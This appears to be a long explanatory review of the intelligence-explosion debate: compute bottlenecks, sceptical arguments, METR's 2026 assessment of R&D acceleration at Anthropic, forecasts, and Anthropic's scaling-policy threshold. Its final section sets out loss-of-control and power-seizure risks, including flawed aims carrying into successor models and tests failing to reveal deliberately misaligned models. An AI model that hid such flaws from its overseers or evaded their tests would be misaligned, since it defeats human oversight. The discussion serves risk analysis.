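Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $\sigma$ for AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all, to see how the companies responded to changing prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period. If compute can replace researchers, companies should buy so much more of it that it takes up a growing share of their budgets. Its share did grow, and they estimated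 $\sigma$ at 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, not just raw computing power. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when they can't do without something. With only this assumption changed, the estimate of $\sigma$ falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments.

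The data are too thin to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, in which about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would bias the results if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if the error was constant. The higher estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below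 the threshold of 1, although at that value the ceiling in the equal-weight formula would be above 300.

Much of the dispute is about what $K$ should count. The number of chips is assumed to be fixed, but when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of these experiments grows along with the labour. The number of possible experiments near the frontier doesn't grow in this way, because the frontier moves too.

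Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that over the past ten years training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips. That made fewer near-frontier experiments possible, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a $\sigma$ close to zero, but weaker evidence against 0.7 or 0.8. The number of researchers rose steeply in the same years and could have made up for part of the shortage.

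Compute can also prevent an explosion without imposing any ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the case where $\sigma$ is 1 and compute carries two-thirds of the weight. Doubling AI labour then raises research effort by only 26%, and the effective value of $r$ falls to a third of what it was. This lowers the central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, below the threshold of 1. The loop would speed up only if labour carried much more of the weight or better software reduced the compute needed for the relevant experiments.

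Davidson's best guess is a $\sigma$ between about 0.83 and 1, and he expects compute to make little difference in the early stages. That seems optimistic, since even in his formula a thousandfold rise in labour speeds up progress only about 10 times at 0.83 and 32 times at 1. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. He and Houlden give about 60% to a much smaller leap, three years of progress in one.

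Helen Toner of CSET points out in the Hindustan Times that consumer demand may also slow AI-powered research, because companies have to divide a limited supply of chips between serving users, training new models and open-ended research. This effect is short-term, since revenue from customers pays for more chips later.

### Work that only people can do

If people still have to do a tenth of the work, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If AI does the other 90% at ten times human speed, the job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it goes 5.3 times as fast. It would go 9.2 times as fast if AI did the 90% at a hundred times human speed, or if AI did 99% of the work at ten times human speed.

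The remaining tasks may be odd ones. The Hindustan Times's example is negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, which people may still do long after they stop writing code. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason. AI might quickly improve the parts of model training where results are easy to check, until the parts it can't improve account for most of the cost. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

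The usual reply is that humans do a smaller share of the work as models improve. Designing new algorithms seemed relatively safe from automation until AlphaEvolve began doing it in 2025. The CSET report also describes a scenario in which progress becomes so fast that the remaining bottlenecks "are soon overcome".

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks how fast the share would have to shrink. In his model, people move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, the most that research output can rise, even with unlimited AI labour, is:

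$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At zero, doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, and automating 90% of tasks gives at most a factor of ten. At 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, it partly can, and the limit rises to a factor of about 370.

To estimate how quickly $\alpha$ rises, Tadepalli used the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person takes. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. After three doublings, people would still be needed for about 6% of the work they were needed for at the start.

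On these figures, the human share is shrinking about three and a half times as fast as an explosion requires, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 8.2 times. The calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends on its length. That is reasonable for programming tasks with a clear goal, but deciding which research question is worth a year's work may be hard for other reasons, and the ability to do longer tasks might not help much. If so, the argument from human-only tasks would hold for longer than Tadepalli's estimate suggests, but it would still be an argument about delay, because it stops applying once AI learns those tasks too.

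### Ideas that get harder to find

In Tadepalli's model, automating more tasks is not enough by itself to cause an intelligence explosion, because the same chips then have to cover more of the work. The compute needed to run AI researchers must also fall fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. A sceptic can deny the explosion outright by disputing that it will fall that fast.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity had fallen in one industry after another. Its best-known example is Moore's law. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the paper's data as in the early 1970s.

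AI research has probably also used up some easy gains, which came from discoveries that can only be made once. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

Nearly everyone accepts that $\beta$, which stands for this effect in the growth model, is above zero, but it rules out an explosion only if it is large enough to push $r$ below 1. Under Moore's law, the 18-fold rise in the workforce was a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times in the same four decades, which puts $r$ for chips at around 5. The true figure is probably lower, because chip-making also relied on ever more expensive factories, which a count of researchers leaves out. Even so, Moore's law is the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find, and its returns might well have been high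 enough for an explosion if the chips had been able to do the research.

The margin is much thinner for AI software. Tadepalli looks mainly at the cost of running a model rather than training one. He pools four estimates to find that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the companies' research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates gives an $r$ of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

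When Tadepalli drew all his inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both of his conditions for an explosion held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges only represent the spread of published evidence. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the 49% does not account for the chip shortage. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of cases, and estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten.

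I think this is the strongest sceptical argument. It does not assume a permanent human advantage or any particular view of intelligence, and the best available estimates of $r$ are too close to the threshold to rule it out.

### Intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, made a more philosophical case in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). According to the summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He sees a brain as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and he thinks the environment is what currently holds people back. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore achieve little more. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected intelligence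 to keep rising as civilisation and AI advance, but at a linear pace.

In the interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* (AI Podcast Clips), Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and gives science as an example. But he says that improving one part of such a system turns another part into the bottleneck, so the result is typically not explosive.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found some valuable criticism in the essay but thought little of its main arguments. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats brute-force search on randomly chosen problems. Aaronson objected that the theorem is irrelevant to the problems AI would face. Chollet had also claimed that people of extraordinary intelligence don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things. Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

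Science is a better example, but it lacks the most important feature of a closed AI loop, which is that the workforce grows with its own output. Discoveries do not directly produce more scientists, whose numbers grew because populations and budgets did. Whether this feature is enough to overcome the next bottleneck again depends on $r$, which we can't determine by reasoning about the nature of intelligence. An AI researcher's surroundings are also unusually easy to change, because they are mostly code and data. Chollet's point is stronger in fields such as medicine, where the experiments involve patients.

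Chollet later added that intelligence has an upper limit. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where each improvement eventually makes almost no difference. He may well be right, but the strength of the objection depends on how close AI already is to that limit. Davidson and Houlden's guesses about the remaining room for improvement span ten orders of magnitude.

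The economist Robin Hanson is often counted among the sceptics because of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson replied that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which spread between firms through trade and copying, so no project could outgrow the whole economy on its own. But he expected growth to accelerate sharply across the economy as a whole. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he suggested that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a week to a month, instead of the roughly 15 years it took at the time.

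Later developments have counted against parts of both positions. Frontier AI has come from companies with thousands of staff and enormous numbers of chips, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a small team with one brilliant idea. But Hanson also admired Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and expected AI to need a great deal of such content. Language models did need it, but they learned it from text through a fairly simple and general training method.

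### Adoption and testing take time

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but were still ordinary technologies. It distinguishes inventing a method, making useful products, and spreading those products through society, each of which happens at its own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do.

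They have kept to this view. In remarks quoted by the publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan pointed out that fewer than 1% of free users and fewer than 7% of paying users had been using ChatGPT's reasoning models each day. He added that recursive self-improvement, if it arrived, would follow the usual pattern. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes a similar observation from Chollet, that AI could not yet perform a single job from 2022 from start to finish, "not even translator or customer support associate".

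This may be right as a forecast about the economy, but it is a much weaker objection to the loop itself, because the people who have to adopt the new tools are the ones who build them. Claude took only about fifteen months to go from writing a few percent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research, so AI could improve rapidly inside a few companies while hospitals and law firms carried on much as before.

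A related objection is that even after an AI has learned everything available in a data centre, it may still need experience of the world, which accumulates slowly. A newsletter post from Forethought replies that software progress includes learning the same things from less data. An AI that found a better way to learn from few examples could apply it to real-world tasks and check the results on the tasks it had access to.

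Cunningham and colleagues cite an opposing view, that most past progress in algorithms was actually progress in data. If that is true, some of the software progress in the estimates of $r$ came from collecting and cleaning data. A closed loop would continue that progress only if AI could produce good training data by itself. AI companies already train models on tasks that other models have written, so the supply is not limited to what people produce. This is much easier for programming, where a computer can check the answer, than for running a business.

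### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio's objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) centres on how easily an AI's work can be checked. He attributes much of AI's recent improvement in coding and mathematics to training on problems with automatically verifiable answers. To improve itself, an AI would also have to do other things, such as noticing that a line of research has failed. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". Assessing any proposed loop therefore requires identifying that signal.

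He also doubts that many copies of one model amount to a research community, because they have the same training and so tend to make the same choices. Salvaggio compares such a sealed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, with each pass adding noise until only noise remains.

His evidence is a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they did not change course when an approach was plainly failing. The study is more relevant to full RSI than another coding score would be, though it was small and tested models that will soon be out of date.

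The microphone comparison works only if the loop gets no feedback from outside itself. AI research does get such feedback, because experiments show whether a new training method reaches a given score with less computing, regardless of what the model that proposed it predicted. Today's partial loops also include human staff, who can supply a new direction when the agents get stuck. Salvaggio's argument therefore counts against closing the loop with current models, but it does not show that a company using them will fail to speed up its research.

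Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that language models are the right starting point. He argues that a system trained to predict text lacks a working model of the physical world and cannot plan properly. He has also argued that its errors accumulate. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. If $e$ is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance.

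The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. In the AI research tests that Chan and colleagues used, runs averaged about 500,000 tokens. If models couldn't recover, they would have to make fewer than one mistake per 700,000 tokens for even half of those runs to stay on course. Models probably make plenty of mistakes and then find and fix many of them, as programmers do.

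One of LeCun's more specific predictions has failed. In a 2022 interview, he said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models available little more than a year later could correctly say what happens to the object. His broader claim, that human-level intelligence needs a different design, remains open. But even if he is right, if language models turned out to be good enough at AI research to help find that design, the need for it would delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

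## What the measurements of 2026 show

The two cases disagree partly about things that can be measured: whether AI progress has sped up, how much of the speed-up is due to AI, and whether chips, data or ideas are running short. Until late 2026, most published figures came from the AI companies. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside study of all three questions at one company.

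### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, the amount of code employees merged, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys and forecasts. They also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they did not ask to try the unreleased models. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check part of the reasoning.

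Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, and they saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months.

METR did not find a closed loop. Staff told the evaluators that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

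### How the index works

The main published figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single test is useful only for a while, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI's index joins many tests into one long scale. It gives each model a capability $C$ and each test a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $\alpha$, and assumes that the model's score on the test will be about:

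$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If $\alpha$ is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model three units above scores 95%. Software then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all known scores together. Because the sets of tests overlap, even two models that never took the same test can be compared.

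Plotting each model's capability against time shows whether progress is speeding up. METR could date unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees gained access. After October 2025, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate.

### How firm the figure is

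The interval makes the estimate look firmer than it is. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but the estimate also depends on how one builds the scale. Capability has no natural unit, so whether ten points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten at the bottom depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. An assumption that stretches the top makes recent progress look faster. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

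If the figure were 1.1, there would be almost no change to explain. The index alone therefore can't support METR's conclusion that the pace has roughly doubled. METR also used other internal evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

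Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that the released models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the pace of progress. One good idea could produce such a jump. The unreleased models make a lasting rise in the pace more plausible, and a lasting rise needs a continuing cause.

The comparison period is another source of doubt. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 25% faster than the measured one, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

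AECI also leaves out much of what researchers do. It consists of tasks that someone can state clearly and that a program or a language model can grade, so it doesn't test decisions such as which experiment to run or when to give up on an idea. The index could therefore grow twice as fast while AI's research judgement improved slowly. But METR also saw evidence that growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

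### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

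The 80% is AI's share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI writing the code they try far more ideas. Sceptics expect this to create a queue for chips. METR looked for signs that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would run short, and found none that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it is not confident in the result.

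Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing. Dean Ball reports in Hyperdimensional that critics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, complained of a lack of empirical rigour, partly because of the redactions, or argued that the gains seem to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than the gains. Ball points out that METR ruled out only training compute. Claude uses inference compute, the chips that run finished models, to write code, design experiments and produce training data, and every frontier developer has expanded its inference compute enormously since the comparison period.

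All three critics work for Anthropic's competitors, but the point about inference compute is sound. It doesn't refute the 80%, since work done by agents on newly bought chips is still done by AI, but it limits what we can infer from the 80% about a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips stays the same. If Anthropic runs ten times as many agents because it has ten times as many chips, the extra labour comes from its budget and will stop growing when the budget does. METR's figures therefore show that AI labour can speed up AI research, but they do not provide an estimate of $r$, the returns to research effort.

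### What a doubling implies for researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress must mean a much larger boost to researchers.

Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half a unit of progress a year. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, it still supplies half a unit, so doubling total progress to two units requires one and a half units from better methods, three times as much as before. If methods used to supply two-thirds of progress, they now have to supply two and a half times as much.

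If labour and chips for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, and their elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is 1, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace then takes nine times the labour. Cotra arrives at a labour multiple of roughly 4 to 9, allowing for uncertainty about the size and causes of the acceleration. She raises her estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so researchers need more help to maintain the pace.

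Her result bears on the dispute over bottlenecks. With a $\sigma$ of 0.7, the value that writers at Epoch AI took from manufacturing, tripling the pace would take about 26 times the labour. With 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because the pace could at most double. So if METR is right about the doubling and its main cause, either chips and labour replace each other more easily than the most pessimistic estimates suggest, or Anthropic's compute for experiments grew faster than before, and the published evidence does not show which.

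Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to what Anthropic's employees say about themselves. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that.

These polls deserve little weight, and METR itself treats them as very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean the company would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author found it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. Someone who votes for 12 in a poll may be answering a different question, such as how much faster a typical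 piece of code gets written.

If AI makes a person 12 times as fast at half of a job and leaves the other half unchanged, the person does the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. People also take on tasks they would never have bothered with before. An engineer who builds a dozen prototypes in a day may feel 12 times as productive, even if only one was worth having.

People can even misjudge whether AI is saving them time. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR (2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed. In a broader survey (METR, 2026), respondents put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times and the gain in speed at 3 times. METR acknowledges that even these estimates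 may be too high.

Records of what people produce avoid some of these problems. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. For example, if code had a weight of one-third in research output and everything else stayed the same, eight times the code would give $8^{1/3} = 2$ times the output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, which is doubtful now that extra lines take so little effort to write. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

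### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's research and development work by how much of it Claude does, rather than measuring how fast the research goes. Claude "collaborates" when it does large chunks of the work under close human direction. It "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

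The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude collaborated on about 90% of the work, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), and about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering by August.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own contribution would affect the whole series. The share also can't be read directly as a speedup. Even if people used to do all of the 26% and Claude now did it instantly, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast, well short of a doubling. Most of the gain would have to come from the work on which Claude collaborates, as METR's interviews also suggest. The saving is smaller if some of the 26% is work that nobody would have done without Claude.

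The rise shows that AI is taking over longer stretches of work. Its speed is more striking than the level reached, because at 26% Anthropic is still far from automating the last few tasks, which would bring most of the gain.

OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it announced its automated research intern, which is supposed to handle tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. A system that needs help that often can still save a great deal of time, but a closed loop would have to run without that help.

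In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technologist and writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's agents produced far more in every phase of research over the same year, so if Naam is right, their output grew without a matching improvement in their ability to do research. Naam wrote before METR's report and about a different company, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other.

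Kirgis and colleagues tested the missing ability directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the study behind Salvaggio's objection. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and their questions came from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' authors rejected both of the agents' results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

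Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge harshly when someone else answers their question, but the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic. The agents that nearly closed the gap in Anthropic's supervision study had a score to raise, whereas the agents here had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. An AI that can raise a score but can't decide what counts as a good answer could easily double the pace of a laboratory whose researchers choose the questions, but it could not yet run the laboratory.

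### Why a steady doubling is not yet an explosion

If METR is right and Anthropic now makes two years of progress every year, then at that pace the company would reach any given level of capability in half the time. That would be a very important change, but it would not be an intelligence explosion, in which progress must keep getting faster.

AI can permanently speed up its own development without causing an explosion. Suppose a company doubles its research staff every year, and $r$ is 1, so software doubles whenever research effort does. Without help from AI, software doubles once a year. If every two doublings of software also double what each researcher gets done, the pace settles at two doublings a year. Research effort then doubles twice a year, once through hiring and once through AI, which is just enough to sustain that pace.

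In general, let $\varphi$ be the number of times each researcher's output doubles when software doubles. In the example it is one half. The pace then settles at this multiple of what it would be without AI:

$$\frac{1}{1-r\varphi}$$

The product $r\varphi$ measures the strength of the feedback, or how much further progress each unit of progress causes. If it is one half, each unit leads to another half unit, which leads to a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2 units.

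| Strength of feedback ($r\varphi$) | Pace, relative to no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

The acceleration sustains itself only in the last row. Once AI does all the research, $\varphi$ is 1, and the condition for this is the usual one, that $r$ is above 1. While people still do part of the work, $\varphi$ is lower and the feedback is weaker. On METR's figures, AI raised Anthropic's pace from about 1.2 to about 2, a factor of 1.7. If that were the settled effect, the feedback strength would be about 0.4, but one year is too short to tell, so this is only a rough indication.

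Cunningham and colleagues study the same question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modeling whether feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They expect growth spurts, which imply that the strength of the feedback could change. It would drop at the end of a spurt but could climb again as AI learned the remaining tasks. An increase matters more when feedback is already strong. In the table, going from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the pace by a fifth, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

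Even a steady doubling requires AI to keep improving. Cotra points out that when progress speeds up, new ideas become harder to find more quickly, while the human workforce grows much as it did before. In the example, AI has to double each researcher's output every year to hold the pace. If AI's help stopped growing, the pace would gradually fall back to its old level.

If the current pace holds, Anthropic will make another two years of progress, measured at the old rate, by October 2027. If the pace falls steadily back to the old rate over the year, the total will be a year and a half. If it doubles over the year, from two to four times the old rate, the total will be about 2.9 years.

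Distinguishing these cases by benchmarks alone would be slow. After six months, the steady case gives 1.0 years of progress and the accelerating case 1.2, a smaller difference than the one METR found between reasonable ways of building the index. After a year, the figures are 2.0 and 2.9, and an interval like the present one, from 1.5 to 2.8, would nearly cover both. Other signs might be clearer. Evidence of an explosion would include a pace that kept rising even though spending on chips and staff did not speed up, and AI making important contributions to training on its own. If the pace rose only as fast as spending, that would suggest ordinary growth.

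### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Anthropic reported on the threshold in its prospectus, a document that companies must file before selling shares to the public and that describes the risks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus.

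There are two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline. Several conditions apply to the doubling:

- Anthropic must observe it or expect it.
- The baseline is both the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
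- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

In its original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed another version, stating that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

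The day before that last filing, Anthropic published safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. The company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. This assessment of one model is compatible with the filing, which made a forecast for the company's research as a whole. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

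METR's figure of 1.9 compares the present pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace before AI made much difference, which is a harder test, so the figure does not answer the question by itself. Cotra nevertheless reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had thought it plausible that Anthropic had done so by mid-July.

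### Forecasts

People who forecast RSI often have different events in mind. Anthropic's Jack Clark means full RSI in his estimate, which The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation index. Thomas Kwa's forecast, listed in METR's *Notes*, comes from a simplified version of a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and published their answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

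| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI system builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Todd, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research; then nearly full automation | Mid-2027; plausibly the end of 2027 |
| *AI 2027* scenario, April 2025 | An AI system codes better than the best engineers at a leading AI company, and does so quickly and cheaply | March 2027 |
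| Kwa, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

The 2028 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because the milestones are defined differently. An AI system could train its own successor while remaining worse than a good lawyer or teacher, so Clark and the Institute's panel could both be right. One of them would have to be wrong if full RSI led to an intelligence explosion, because a system improving that quickly would soon learn the other occupations too. Most of the panel presumably doubts that full RSI is near or that it would have this effect.

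Todd's method is the simplest and the least reliable. A share that rises from almost nothing to 26% in six months must slow down before it reaches 100%, and the last tasks may be the hardest. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself, and the figures above don't establish that it is.

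Recent forecasting errors, however, have mostly been underestimates. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Clark, Kwa and the Institute's panel made their forecasts before METR published its report, so they could not take its findings into account.

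## How a self-improvement loop could end in catastrophe

People worry that a self-improvement loop could lead to catastrophe in two ways. Humans could lose control of AI systems whose aims differ from theirs, or a small group could use obedient systems to seize power. The danger comes from what the research produces and who controls it, not from the faster pace of research alone.

Chan and colleagues discuss both, along with a more general worry that a loop would make the dangers AI poses anyway arrive sooner, before defences are ready. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

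### Loss of control

This argument is about alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend. No company can yet guarantee that its systems are aligned.

1. AI does more of the research than people can review. This is already happening.
2. A flaw in one model's aims affects the training of the next. Researchers have produced something like this in a small experiment, but for a company's main models it is still an argument.
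3. Tests fail to reveal the flaw. This has happened with models that researchers misaligned on purpose.
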